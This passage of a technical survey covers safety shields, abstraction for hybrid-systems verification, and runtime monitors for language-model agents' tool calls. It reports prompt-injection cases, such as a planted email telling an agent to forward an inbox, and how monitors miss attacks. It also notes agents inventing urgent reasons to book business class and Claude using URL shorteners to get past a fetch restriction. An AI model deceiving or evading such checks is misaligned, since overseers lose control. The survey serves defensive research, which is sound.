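P(x′ | x, y, a) = P(x′ | x, a) for every y,

which means that the dropped features never affect how the kept features change. The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. With no steps left, the risk is 1 if x is unsafe and 0 otherwise, so it depends only on x. If the risk with h steps left depends only on x, then the risk with h + 1 steps left is

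min_a Σ P(x′ | x, a) · risk_h(x′)

for every safe x, and this again depends only on x.

Now suppose the ghosts sped up as the dots ran out. A move might have a 1% risk early in the game and a 30% risk late. If nine tenths of the data come from early play, the quotient gives the move a single risk of 3.9%, so a shield with a 5% limit would permit it even late in the game.

The condition is a case of the *Markov assumption*, which states that the probabilities of the next abstract state depend only on the current abstract state and the action. It can fail for the payment assistant as well. A rule that the account must never be overdrawn concerns only the balance, but if rent is due tomorrow, a model without scheduled payments will underestimate the risk of paying a bill today.

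The worst-case shields of Alshiekh and colleagues only need an abstraction that allows every change in x that some value of y makes possible. Dropping a feature can then make the shield block safe actions, but not allow unsafe ones.

### Shields without a known model

So far the designer has had to know how the environment behaves. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that learns a model of the environment while the controller trains. The method stores the observed sequences of actions and outcomes as a tree and merges points in the tree that look alike. If an action led to a crash at one point, the shield also blocks it at the merged points, even if the controller has never tried it there. The shield treats an action with no recorded outcome as safe, because the controller could not explore otherwise.

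In seven benchmarks with 30 training runs each, this method gave the fewest training episodes with unwanted behavior. In a car-racing task, the number fell by 77% compared with unshielded training, but in a grid shared with another robot it fell only from 6,996 to 5,623. The guarantee holds only once the learned automaton covers everything the real system can do. Until then the shield learns from violations, which may be acceptable in a simulator but is a poor way to protect a bank account.

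In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) collect their data beforehand by trying every action in every abstract state many times in a simulator. They then compute a confidence interval for the probability of each outcome, and the shield uses the worst probabilities within these intervals.

It also keeps a *violation budget*, which starts at the risk the rule allows. Before each action, the controller assigns a budget to every possible next state. The average of these budgets under the worst probabilities must not exceed the current budget. In the three-step example with a limit of 20%, the first shortcut's 10% chance of disaster uses up half the budget, which leaves 0.1 / 0.9, or about 11%, if the run survives. The second shortcut would need 19%, so the shield blocks it. The budget also solves the problem of the two rooms, because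 the controller must decide in advance how much risk to take in each.

Sampling can't prove that an event is impossible. If an action has the same outcome 1,000 times in a row, a 95% confidence interval allows up to a 0.37% chance of a different outcome. When the possible transitions aren't known, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume a minimum probability for any transition that exists. With a minimum of 1%, about 370 identical outcomes are enough to rule out others at that confidence level. This assumption is hard to justify when an attacker writes the emails, since an attack that is rare in the data can become common the next day.

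They tested the method on two variants of three environments, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action and an overall confidence of 95%. The robust shields met the required safety level wherever they could be built. With few samples they gave up reward, and in one Pac-Man variant the intervals were at first too wide for any shield to exist. Shields that treated the observed frequencies as exact often missed the required level at small and moderate sample sizes. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, repeated with three random seeds, so the experiments support the proof but couldn't detect rare failures. (Other methods certify shields from agent logs.)

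Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, automate much of the remaining work. Their Python library, TEMPESTPY, computes the risk of every action and connects the shield to standard training software. The user still has to supply:

- a finite model of the environment, with either probabilities or an adversary
- a translation function from the controller's observations to states of that model
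- the rule, which may include a time horizon, and the highest acceptable risk, for example 5% within 15 steps
- a fallback action, if the shield replaces choices instead of listing permitted ones.

The translation function is the abstraction map, written in Python. The library's guarantee applies to the model, so an error in this function can undermine the guarantee even if the risk calculation is correct. For grid worlds built with a companion library, the software generates the model from the environment, so no translation is needed. TEMPESTPY has to list every state of the model, which limits it to small models.

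### Carrying shields over to language-model agents

These shields assume a finite set of actions, known dynamics wherever safety is at stake, correct labels, and a safe action in every state. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) adapts shielding to language models that follow written procedures, and its system has to deal with each of these assumptions.

Anand and colleagues use a manual for booking business trips as their example. The agent must check the distance before booking, may not book flights under 500 kilometers, and may book business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is left. One language model translates the manual into temporal logic and constraints on tool arguments. A second writes test traces and judges whether they comply, and a third helps settle disagreements. The researchers note that agreement between the translation and the tests is evidence,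 but not proof, that the translation is right.

The set of actions is finite only if one ignores their arguments, so MENTOR checks the arguments separately. It compiles the temporal rules into a finite game in which the agent chooses tools and the environment chooses results, and it uses a constraint solver to check the arguments, which can be arbitrary strings. It tracks each route on its own, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking to Montreal. This works well when each tool does one thing. If a tool runs arbitrary code, its name gives almost no information about what a call will do, and the constraints on its argument would have to cover every possible program.

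MENTOR needs little knowledge of the environment's dynamics, because the manual's rules concern the order of calls and results that have already arrived. Its game lets the environment return any result in the specification's vocabulary and needs no probabilities. Rules about the outside world are harder, since preventing an overdraft, for example, still requires a model of what else can change the balance.

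Correct labels are easy to get in simulated environments. When Alshiekh and colleagues shielded the submarine game Seaquest, the controller received only the screen image, but the shield read oxygen, depth and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. MENTOR has no such access, so a language model turns the task description into a structured request and gives each free-text tool result at most one label from a short list. Because the model takes urgency from the task, an agent can't get permission to book business class by inventing an urgent reason, which unshielded agents often tried to do. But if the model labels a 700-kilometer route as short, the shield will forbid flights on that route for the rest of the run. A later section covers such errors.

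When rules only forbid things, the agent usually has a safe action, because it can decline or stop. But manuals also require things. MENTOR treats stopping as a tool call and refuses it while a required booking is still open. This partly enforces "eventually book the trip", since the agent can't declare the task finished too early, but the booking may still never succeed. If every permitted train and flight is full, the agent has no compliant way to finish, and MENTOR keeps refusing to let it stop until the number of calls reaches a preset limit. When no action is safe, TEMPESTPY instead permits the least risky ones.

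Blocking alone can also leave a language model stuck, because the model may keep proposing the same forbidden call. MENTOR's *prompt shield* therefore returns the rule that the call would break and suggests a permitted call. A second version, the *token shield*, changes the model's next-word probabilities to rule out the names of forbidden tools and make those of useful tools more likely. This requires access to those probabilities. The finished call still goes through the full check, because two arguments that are each acceptable can break a rule together.

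Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it as solved only if all five runs succeeded. On 47 tasks from the Operations domain of MANTRA, a benchmark for following procedures, the open-weight model Gemma 4 solved 51% without a shield and 72% with the prompt shield. It solved 62% with AgentSpec, using rules from MENTOR's translation process, and 28% with DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call. Each figure has a standard error of about seven points, so the prompt shield's lead over AgentSpec could be due to chance.

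The gains varied widely. On 51 banking tasks from another benchmark, Llama 3.1 went from 0% to 76% with the prompt shield, while Claude Haiku 4.5 went only from 23% to 26% on MANTRA's retail tasks. These scores combine safety with task completion, so they don't show how many of the remaining failures were forbidden calls and how many were unfinished tasks. MENTOR also checks only tool calls, so it can miss an agent that books the right flight but tells the traveler the wrong departure time.

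## Dividing continuous states into cells in hybrid-systems verification

The small storage tank in the last section had 24 game states only because its levels were whole liters. A real tank has infinitely many levels, so no program can list its states, and a designer has to group them before a program can search them. Researchers in hybrid-systems verification have studied this grouping for decades, mostly for physical systems whose equations they know.

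A *hybrid system* has a state that changes both continuously and in jumps. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) uses a bouncing ball as its running example. The ball's state is its height and velocity, which change smoothly under gravity while it is in the air. When the ball hits the ground, its velocity instantly reverses and shrinks by a random amount between 3% and 15%.

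Alur, Dang and Ivančić formally define a hybrid system in *Predicate Abstraction for Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems*. It has a finite set of *locations*, such as "heater on" and "heater off", and some continuous variables. Each location has a differential equation for the variables and a condition under which the system may stay there. Other rules describe the jumps between locations. A full state consists of a location and the values of the variables.

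A hybrid system is safe if no run leads from a starting state to a bad one. Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues point out in *Hybrid Automata* that no algorithm can decide safety for every system, even within very restricted classes.

### From infinitely many states to a finite graph

*Predicate abstraction* replaces the exact question with one about a finite graph. Saïdi and Graf, in *Construction of abstract state graphs with PVS* (1997), start from a list of predicates on a program's variables and group states that agree on every predicate into one abstract state. To find the possible successors of each abstract state, a theorem prover tries to prove, for each predicate, that it must be true or must be false after the step. If neither proof succeeds, both values remain possible.

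Alur, Dang and Ivančić apply the idea to hybrid systems. With m locations and k predicates, the graph has at most m · 2ᵏ abstract states. It has an edge from A to B if some state in A can move to some state in B. The jumps are fairly easy to handle, but the continuous motion is harder. For linear dynamics, their tool computes the regions the system can reach from A at times r, 2r, 3r and so on, and encloses them in a polyhedron that also covers the states reached in between. If the polyhedron overlaps B, the tool adds the edge.

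A *grid* is the special case in which every predicate, such as "the speed is at least 10 m/s", compares one variable with a fixed number. The abstract states are then boxes, usually called *cells*.

### Why a safe graph means a safe system

The argument uses a *simulation relation*, which links each state of the system to a state of the graph. Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, state two conditions. Linked states must give the same observation, and whenever the system can step to a new state, the linked graph state must have a step to a state linked to that new one. For a safety proof, the first condition can be relaxed to require only that every bad state lies in a cell marked bad.

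Suppose a run s₀, s₁, …, sₙ ends in a bad state, and let cᵢ be the cell that contains sᵢ. Because every step has a matching edge, the graph contains the path c₀ → c₁ → … → cₙ, and cₙ is marked bad. So if the graph has no path from a starting cell to a bad cell, the system has no run from a starting state to a bad state.

Some paths through the cells match no run of the system. A path c₀ → c₁ → c₂ requires only that some state in c₀ leads into c₁ and some state in c₁ leads into c₂, but the state reached in c₁ may not be one that leads into c₂. A path that no run can follow is *spurious*, and a spurious path to an unsafe cell can make the designer reject a safe system.

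Some hybrid systems have finite graphs with no spurious paths. *Discrete abstractions of hybrid systems* (2000) surveys classes for which a finite graph preserves every property that temporal logic can express. Systems in these classes have either very simple continuous motion, as in a system of clocks, or strict limits on their jumps. In other hybrid systems, a designer usually has to accept some spurious paths, and their number depends on the predicates.

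### A braking car

Suppose a car is driving toward a wall and can brake at 5 m/s². From speed v it needs v²/(2 · 5) meters to stop. A state is *lost* if the distance to the wall is shorter than that.

One cell covers speeds from 10 to 12 m/s and distances from 10 to 15 m. At 10 m/s and almost 15 m from the wall, the car can stop with nearly 5 m to spare, but at almost 12 m/s and 10 m from the wall, it needs about 14.4 m and will crash. A shield that reads only the cell gets the same input for both states, so it has to treat the whole cell as unsafe, even though the car can still stop from 57% of the cell's area.

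Smaller cells help only partly. If the designer divides this cell into ten, each 1 m/s wide and 1 m long, only two contain no lost states. The boundary between safe and lost states is a curve, and every cell it crosses contains both.

The motion of the car makes matters worse. Call three of the small cells A, B and C:

| Cell | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) | Contains lost states |
|---|---|---|---|
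| A | 10 to 11 | 13 to 14 | no |
| B | 9 to 10 | 10 to 11 | no |
| C | 8 to 9 | 8 to 9 | yes |

Braking for 0.2 seconds reduces the speed by 1 m/s. It takes some states in A to B, and some states in B to C. The graph therefore has a path from A to a cell with lost states even under full braking, so an algorithm that computes the safe cells has to delete A. But the path is spurious, because a real car that starts in A and brakes always stops with at least 0.9 m to spare.

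A single feature removes the error. Let the *margin* be the distance minus the stopping distance, q = d − v²/10. Under full braking, d changes at the rate −v and v at the rate −5, so q changes at the rate

−v − (2v/10) · (−5) = −v + v = 0.

Two abstract states, "margin at least zero" and "margin below zero", are enough to prove that a car that can still stop will do so if it brakes. The margin stays constant while the car brakes, so braking never leads from the first state to the second, and every crash at positive speed has a negative margin.

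A shield that sometimes lets the car keep its speed has to read the speed as well as the margin. If the shield acts every 0.1 seconds, each interval without braking uses up 0.1v meters of margin. With 1 m of margin left, a car moving at 8 m/s may keep its speed because it will use 0.8 m, but a car moving at 12 m/s must brake because it would otherwise use 1.2 m.

### Better coordinates for the grid

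The bouncing ball in the 2023 study by Brorholt and colleagues poses a harder version of the same problem. Every 0.1 seconds a player may hit the ball downward, which works only if the ball is at least 4 m high. The shield must keep the ball from coming to rest. Most of the work is in finding the graph's edges, and the shield then follows from the same kind of game as the storage tank's.

A reachability tool that includes every possible edge took 41 hours. Brorholt and colleagues instead simulated each action from 16 evenly spaced points in every cell and added an edge to each cell that a simulation reached. This took 19 minutes. However, sampling can miss an edge, and then the proof that a safe graph means a safe system no longer applies.

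The researchers therefore tested the shield with a controller that chose its actions at random, and found no violations in a million runs. This implies, with 99% confidence, that more than 99.999% of such runs are safe. With a coarser grid and only four points per cell, the test found an unsafe run. Random actions are a reasonable test for a ball, but they provide little evidence about how the shield would perform with a controller that searches for its gaps.

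In another of their test cases, similar to the braking car, a car has to follow a second car without hitting it. With about 190,000 cells, the method classified even the starting state as unsafe. It needed a grid of about 1.5 million cells to obtain a shield.

*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) changes the features instead of shrinking the cells. Its simplest example is a point that circles an obstacle. On a coarse grid of horizontal and vertical position, the unsafe marking spreads from cell to cell until it covers the whole grid, although every orbit outside the obstacle is safe. If the grid uses angle and radius, the marking doesn't spread, because the radius of an orbit never changes.

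To find the successors of a cell in the new grid, their method maps the cell back to every original state with those features, even when several states share the same features. It then applies the system's equations to those states and maps the results forward to the grid. Their Theorem 1 therefore holds for any choice of features, provided that the computation finds every successor. A bad choice can make the shield block too much or leave no safe cell at all, but it can't make the shield allow an unsafe action.

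They tested three systems:

| System | Original features | New features | Cells before | Cells after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite avoiding obstacles | horizontal and vertical position | angle and radius | 176,400 | 27,300 |
| Bouncing ball | height and velocity | energy and velocity | 520,000 | 650 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | angle and angular velocity | angle and offset from a fitted curve | 900 | 400 |

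The researchers chose the grid sizes by eye so that the old and new shields looked similar, which makes the ratios approximate. For the ball, the computation time fell from 19 minutes to 1.3 seconds.

The ball's energy plays the same role as the car's margin, since it stays constant in free fall. Energy alone is not enough, because a ball with a given energy may be above or below the 4 m at which the player can hit it. Energy and height together also fail. Every cell comes out unsafe because these two values determine the ball's speed but not whether it is rising or falling. Energy and velocity determine the full state.

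For the pole, the researchers knew of no useful constant quantity. A 20-by-20 grid gave no safe cells when they ran the computation to the end, so they stopped it after three steps. The result showed roughly where the boundaries between permitted actions lay. They fitted a cubic curve midway between those boundaries and used the offset from it as the new feature. The curve only guides the choice of feature, so an inaccurate fit does not invalidate the guarantee.

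*Uppaal Coshy* (2025) presents a tool that computes shields and supports such transformations. The tool computed a 1,300-cell shield for the ball in five seconds and then merged the cells into 79 regions. The designer still has to write the transformation and its inverse.

### Adding predicates after a false alarm

A spurious path can also help to find a missing predicate. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), turn this into an automatic loop:

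1. Build a coarse graph from the conditions that appear in the program and the rule.
2. Search the graph for a violation. If there is none, the system is safe.
3. If the search finds a path to a bad state, follow it in the concrete model. Start with all the starting states in the first group, compute which states they can reach in the second group, and continue along the path. If some states remain at the end, the violation is real.
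4. If no states remain at some point, the path is spurious. Split the last group that the run could reach, so that this path disappears, and return to step 2.

The check of the path from A through B to C starts with every state in A. After 0.2 seconds of braking, those that land in B are all more than 10.9 m from the wall. After another 0.2 seconds they are all more than 9 m away, so none of them is in C, and the path is spurious. The states in B that do lead into C are all less than 10.9 m from the wall. The new predicate "the distance is at least 10.9 m" separates the two sets and removes the path.

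But the graph then has another spurious path, which runs through the far part of B down to speeds of 5 to 6 m/s and distances of 3 to 4 m, where some states are again lost. The loop would have to cut again there. The predicate "the distance is at least the stopping distance" would remove all of these paths at once, but a procedure that only cuts boxes into smaller boxes will never generate it.

Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the coarsest split that removes a path is NP-hard, so they use a faster method that may split more than necessary. If the system has finitely many states, the loop must end, because no group can become smaller than one state. With continuous variables, the loop may never end.

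Their largest test was a Fujitsu chip design with about 350 variables, which two existing model checkers could not handle. The method abstracted 144 of the variables, refined the abstraction three times and found a subtle error. In *Counter-Example Guided Predicate Abstraction of Hybrid Systems*, Alur, Dang and Ivančić later used spurious paths to find predicates for hybrid systems automatically.

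In their paper on reachability, Alur, Dang and Ivančić show that some finite set of predicates is enough to prove the safety of runs with a limited duration and number of jumps, provided every such run stays at least some fixed distance away from the bad states. The designer still has to choose the predicates, and Alur and his colleagues write that success "crucially depends" on finding the interesting ones.

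### Approximate models and coarse sensors

An exact simulation relation requires the system and its model to give identical observations. This is often too strict for physical systems, so Girard and Pappas allow the observations to differ by a bounded amount. In an *approximate simulation* with precision δ, the observations start within δ of each other, and the model can match every step of the system so that the observations stay within δ.

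Safety then carries over to the real system if the model stays far enough from unsafe states. If a simplified model predicts a car's position to within half a meter at all times, and the model car never comes within half a meter of the wall, the real car never hits it. The method needs a *metric*, a measure of distance between two states or observations. *Approximate simulation relations for hybrid systems* extends the method to systems whose state can jump as well as change continuously.

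*Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (Reissig, Weber and Rungger, 2015) addresses two practical problems. Under an ordinary simulation relation, carrying out a safe strategy found for the graph can require knowing the real system's exact state, but the sensors may report only the cell. The controller may also have to include the whole graph, which can have millions of states and billions of edges.

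A *feedback refinement relation* avoids both problems. *Barrier Function-based Distributed Symbolic Controller for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) states the two conditions, which must hold whenever state x belongs to cell c:

- Every action that the graph offers in c is available in x.
- If the controller takes such an action in x, every cell to which the resulting state may belong is among the successors of c in the graph.

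Reissig and colleagues prove that a relation of this kind is necessary and sufficient for a controller that reads only the cell. Their theory needs no metric on the states. It also allows a state to belong to several cells, so it covers a sensor that may report either of two neighboring cells. The graph must then include the successors of every cell the sensor might report.

### Checking the model while the system runs

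All these guarantees fail if the real system departs from the model, as when someone pours a bucket of water into the storage tank. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method that detects such a mismatch and switches to a safe fallback action.

Their example is also a water tank. It has capacity m, and the controller sets the net flow f at least once every ε seconds. Let x₀ be the level at the last decision and x the level t seconds later. A run fits the model if

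−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x₀)/ε,  x = x₀ + f · t,  x₀ ≥ 0,  x ≥ 0,  0 ≤ t ≤ ε.

The first condition limits the controller's choice, the second describes how the water should rise or fall, and the rest state the range in which the model applies. A theorem prover derives the formula from the model and proves that any run satisfying the formula fits the model. Because the prover does the difficult reasoning in advance, the monitor only has to do arithmetic. In practice, the second condition needs some slack for sensor errors.

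Mitsch and Platzer derive three monitors in this way. With a 100-liter tank and at most four seconds between decisions, they would work as follows:

- The *controller monitor* checks a decision before it takes effect. At 98 liters, it rejects any inflow above 0.5 liters per second.
- The *model monitor* checks what has happened since the last decision. If the level was 90 liters and the inflow 0.5, the level should be 92 after four seconds. A reading of 95 reveals the bucket.
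- The *prediction monitor* allows for small deviations in the future. If the true inflow may exceed the setting by 0.1 liters per second, an inflow of 0.5 at 98 liters could bring the level to 100.4, so this monitor rejects it.

The model monitor may react too late, because the tank may already have overflowed when the reading arrives. The prediction monitor acts in time only if the designer knows a limit on how far the real system can deviate from the model. Mitsch and Platzer note that no guarantee is possible without such a limit, as with a bucket of any size.

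### What carries over to language-model agents

The payment assistant lacks three things that these methods use. The first is a useful distance between states. Account numbers that differ in one digit can belong to different people, and "pay it" and "don't pay it" differ by one word. A program can turn texts into vectors and measure the distance between them, but nothing guarantees that an agent will behave similarly after two texts whose vectors are close. A later section covers attempts to learn a space in which distance better predicts behavior.

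Distances still make sense for numbers. If the shield's figure for the account balance may be off by up to 5 euros, the shield can still prevent an overdraft by requiring that figure to stay above 5 euros after each payment. Approximate simulation is based on the same reasoning.

An agent's setting also lacks known dynamics, since no equation gives the next email from a stranger or the model's reply to it. A designer can assume that anything may come next, as in MENTOR's game for tool results, but this assumption makes nearly every state unsafe under a rule that depends on what other people will do.

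The third gap is the lack of a concrete model for checking suspicious paths. Suppose the graph has a path where the assistant reads a forged invoice, gets the user's approval for a different bill and then pays the forger. A tester can try to reproduce the path with a copy of the agent and a simulated bank. One success proves that the path is real, but even a thousand failures don't rule it out, because an email with different wording might succeed. The car's equations settle whether a path is real, but for the assistant the evidence has to come from tests and logs, which a later section discusses.

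Several of the ideas need none of these. One is to choose a feature that follows the rule's boundary, as the margin does for the car. For the daily cap on payments to each recipient, that feature is the allowance left after the payment, and the monitor only has to check its sign.

A designer can also split a mixed group without equations, as long as someone can say which histories in it were good. The designer can separate the electricity bill from the forged invoice this way. Without equations, however, there is no automatic proof that the split was justified.

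The conditions for a feedback refinement relation also carry over, because they don't require a metric. They suggest a way to handle an unreliable labeler. If the labeler may report *confirmed* as either true or false for the same history, the shield should permit only actions that are safe under both values. This makes the shield cautious and requires the designer to know which mistakes the labeler can make.

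Finally, a monitor can check the parts of the environment that follow known rules. After a transfer of 84 euros, the balance should fall by 84 euros plus any fee. If it falls by 900, the shield's model of the payment tool is wrong, and the assistant should stop. If money leaves the account and no transfer call or known standing order explains it, the event vocabulary probably lacks an event for the action that sent it.

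## Turning tool calls into events a monitor can check

Before a rule can apply to something an agent does, the monitor has to record it as an event, and the designer decides how much detail the event keeps. The payment assistant's transfer could enter the trace in four forms:

| Level | Event in the trace | What the event leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "I'm paying the electricity bill now" | whether any money moves |
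| Tool name | a transfer | the payee and the amount |
| Arguments | a transfer of 84 euros to the account ending in 4471 | where the account number came from |
| Effect | 84 euros move to the account ending in 4471 | why the money moved |

Most agent monitors work with tool calls. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. An agent affects the outside world only through its tools, and a call has a name and typed arguments that a program can check, while free text has no fixed structure.

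Some harm consists only of text, though. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written rules into checks on tool calls. With these checks in place, the AgentDojo benchmark still counted 10.5% of the attacks on a Llama-based Slack agent as successful, although no malicious call had run. This happens when the attacker only wants the agent to write something, so there is no call to block, or when the benchmark treats a call as a success even though the checks stopped the agent's attempt.

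A rule about one tool also doesn't cover other ways to get the same result. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases of Claude working around a restriction, such as by using URL shorteners to get past its fetch tool's limits.

Designers can overlook such routes even in a small system they built themselves. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) monitor a simulated agent that plans medical evacuations. One of their rules limits which computers may hold a casualty's record. Late in the project, they found three tools that could put a record on a forbidden computer without triggering the check: one created records, one copied them and one summarized them. They added a test that tries to put a record on a forbidden computer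 with each record-placing tool and requires every attempt to be refused. The test still depends on someone knowing which tools can place records.

A rule about an effect, such as "no forbidden computer holds this record", covers every way of causing that effect if the monitor checks it after every call. But to block a call, the shield has to know its effect in advance. The evacuation shield applies each call to a copy of its simulated world, checks the copy, and discards the change if it breaks a rule. A designer has no such copy of a real bank, and would have to model what each call does.

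Effects also don't reveal purpose. Deleting a file leaves the disk in the same state whether the user or a stranger's email asked for it. Some facts appear only in text. In one of the simulated attacks, the agent changes a medical flight's manifest so that the cargo field looks harmless while the free-text description lists ammunition.

### Rules about the next call

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a language in which each rule has a trigger, some predicates and an enforcement. Their opening example is an agent that the user asks to send $100 to Bob. Bob may be the user's son, but he could also be a new colleague with the same name. The rule has these parts:

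- *Trigger*: the agent is about to call the transfer tool.
- *Check*: the recipient is not a family member.
- *Enforce*: ask the user to inspect the transfer.

A rule takes effect only if all its predicates are true when its trigger occurs. It can then ask the user, stop the agent, run a fixed action, or have the language model reconsider its plan.

For an agent that writes code, every action is "run this Python program", so the predicates have to examine the program's code. One rule prompts the user to inspect any program that requests a web address outside an approved list and also writes output. The predicates don't check whether the output came from the website, so a program that downloads a file from an unlisted address and prints "done" would presumably trigger the rule too. Wang and colleagues note that tracking how data moves through the program would make the check more accurate.

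The researchers tested the code rules on 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent planned 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In two categories, the programs turned out not to contain the fault in question. The rules flagged 91% of the programs in the other categories, though only 3 of 25 in the side-channel vulnerability category. When the researchers inspected the flagged programs, they let about one in six run because it could do no harm.

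The rules for a simulated household robot worked better. One rule stops the robot from pouring liquid onto any object that isn't on a list of things that may get wet. The robot completed up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category without the rules and none with them, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In the driving tests, every run complied with the traffic rules.

The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results are little evidence of how well such rules handle risks that nobody has described. In a harder test, OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules after seeing a tenth of the coding cases, and they caught 87% of the risky code in the rest. For driving, o1 wrote rules without seeing any example scenarios, and they prevented violations in five of eight scenarios.

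AgentSpec permits any call that no rule catches, whereas Progent blocks any call that no rule permits. In Shi and colleagues' main example, the user asks an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted to the user's Slack account, so a language model proposes rules that let the agent read mail, look up the account and post to Slack. Once the lookup returns the account name, another update limits messages to that account. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. Progent blocks that call because no rule permits sending email.

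The model that proposes new rules reads the same emails, so the same trick can work on it. For this reason, a solver, a program that determines whether logical constraints can all hold at once, compares each update with the current rules. An update that only removes permissions takes effect immediately, and one that adds any needs approval. In the AgentDojo tests, 6% of updates needed approval. This guarantees that permissions never grow without approval, but the protection depends on how well the approver judges updates, and one available setting approves everything automatically.

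On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, Progent lowered the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents remained about as useful on both. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the guarantee also depends on correct and complete rules, which are hard to write by hand. In the example, the Slack rule fixes the recipient but allows any message, so it would not stop an agent that an email had tricked into posting a false summary.

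### Five rules for all tools

Writing rules for every tool takes a lot of work. Kekatos and colleagues tested whether five general rules could replace them. They sort risky actions into five classes by searching each tool's name for keywords, and apply the same rule to every class:

G (risky → O approved)

An action in the class must come after an approval. The researchers replayed recorded runs through a monitor without running any agent. These are the results for GPT-4o on AgentDojo:

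| Class of action | Examples of keywords | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying data | delete, cancel, purge | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Removing protection | disable, unlock | 0% | 0% |
| Committing money | send_money, purchase | 26.8% | 13.0% |
| Sending data out | send_email, upload | 27.9% | 10.6% |
| Operating or configuring something | set, execute, install | 16.2% | 6.5% |
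| Any of the five | | 70.1% | 29.3% |

In total, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks and 36 of 123 benign runs. A rule fired before the last harmful call in 52.4% of the successful attacks, and at that call in another 17.7%. In the latter cases, a shield that checks calls before they run could still block that call.

These rates are too poor for blocking. If one run in a hundred contained a successful attack, about 98% of the flagged runs would be harmless. Kekatos and colleagues recommend the rules only for choosing which runs a person should review.

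In a replay of STAC, a collection of 483 attacks whose individual calls look harmless, the rules flagged the final harmful call in 347 attacks (71.8%). Most of the others end in an action outside the five classes, such as editing a spam rule or changing a calendar. Four monitors, including one with a machine-checked proof, flagged the same number of attacks, so a bug in the monitoring software probably didn't cause the misses.

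On R-Judge, a set of labeled agent records, the rules barely separated unsafe from safe behavior. They flagged 71 of 301 unsafe records (23.6%) and 44 of 270 safe ones (16.3%). Most of the unsafe records involve leaked private information, misinformation or bad advice, and a monitor can't detect any of these from the types of action.

The rules were meant to depend on history, but on these recordings they hardly do. Because the AgentDojo runs contain no approval events, for reasons that the next section covers, the rule reduces to

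G ¬risky

or "never take a risky action". A list of forbidden keywords would give the same verdicts. Approvals are also very rare in the other two collections.

### From four calls to two events

STAC's chain number 395 is one of the few with an approval event. An earlier section mentioned its four calls, and the keyword search treats them as follows:

| Tool | Matching keyword | Event |
|---|---|---|
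| search_db | none | none |
| read | none | none |
| confirm_for_deletion | confirm | approval(395) |
| delete | delete | destructive(395) |

The number 395 in both events identifies the chain, so that an approval in one chain can't permit an action in another. The events omit the arguments, so they would be the same even if the agent had asked about one record and deleted a different one.

STAC contains only attacks, so the monitor missed one when it raised no alert on this chain. The agent itself called the tool that counts as approval, and the tool's name is the only evidence in the trace that anyone agreed.

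### Errors in sorting the tools

Kekatos and colleagues tested the keywords on 54 tools that they had labeled by hand. The keyword search assigned 30 classes to these tools, and 27 were right, a precision of 0.90. It found 27 of the 32 classes in the hand labels, a recall of 0.84. It did worst on tools that send data out, where it missed two of six.

A single keyword can greatly change how many attacks a monitor flags. The first version of the approval list contained "ack", short for "acknowledge". Those letters also occur in "slack", so the monitor counted every call to invite_user_to_slack as an approval and ignored all risky actions after it. The recorded Slack runs contained 595 of these miscounted calls. Correcting the error raised the share of attacks flagged in those runs from 40.3% to 63.9%.

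The researchers then repeated the replay with four ways of assigning classes:

| Assignment | AgentDojo attacks flagged | AgentDojo benign runs flagged | STAC attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 70.1% | 29.3% | 71.8% |
| Keywords, with the 54 tools corrected by hand | 79.9% | 43.9% | 73.1% |
| Keywords, plus any classes they missed | 79.9% | 43.9% | 73.1% |
| Keywords, ignoring tools that match several classes | 69.0% | 26.0% | 61.7% |

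Correcting the labels made the monitor worse at distinguishing attacks from ordinary work. It flagged attacks 2.4 times as often as benign runs with the original keywords, but only 1.8 times as often with the corrected labels. With more accurate labels, the monitor detects more risky actions, but it can't distinguish the legitimate ones because the trace doesn't include approvals.

### Rules that connect one call to another

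A trace with more detail allows more precise rules. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) records each call as an event with an action, named arguments, a success or error status, and a limited part of the output. An agent may read a file with a shell command or with a dedicated tool, and VIGIL turns both into the same kind of event.

Their main example is a program that finds moving objects in video from a car's camera. The agent first estimates how the camera itself moved, and then uses this estimate, M, to separate moving objects from the background. A rule requires the agent to validate M before using it. In the recorded run, the agent skips this step and validates only the final result. A rule that says "validate something before the end" would accept this run. VIGIL's rule uses a variable x:

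G (use(x) → O validate(x))

The two x's must have the same value, so validating the final result doesn't permit the use of M. Requiring matching values would also solve the two-bill problem from the payment assistant's first loose predicate, if the trace recorded which payment the user confirmed.

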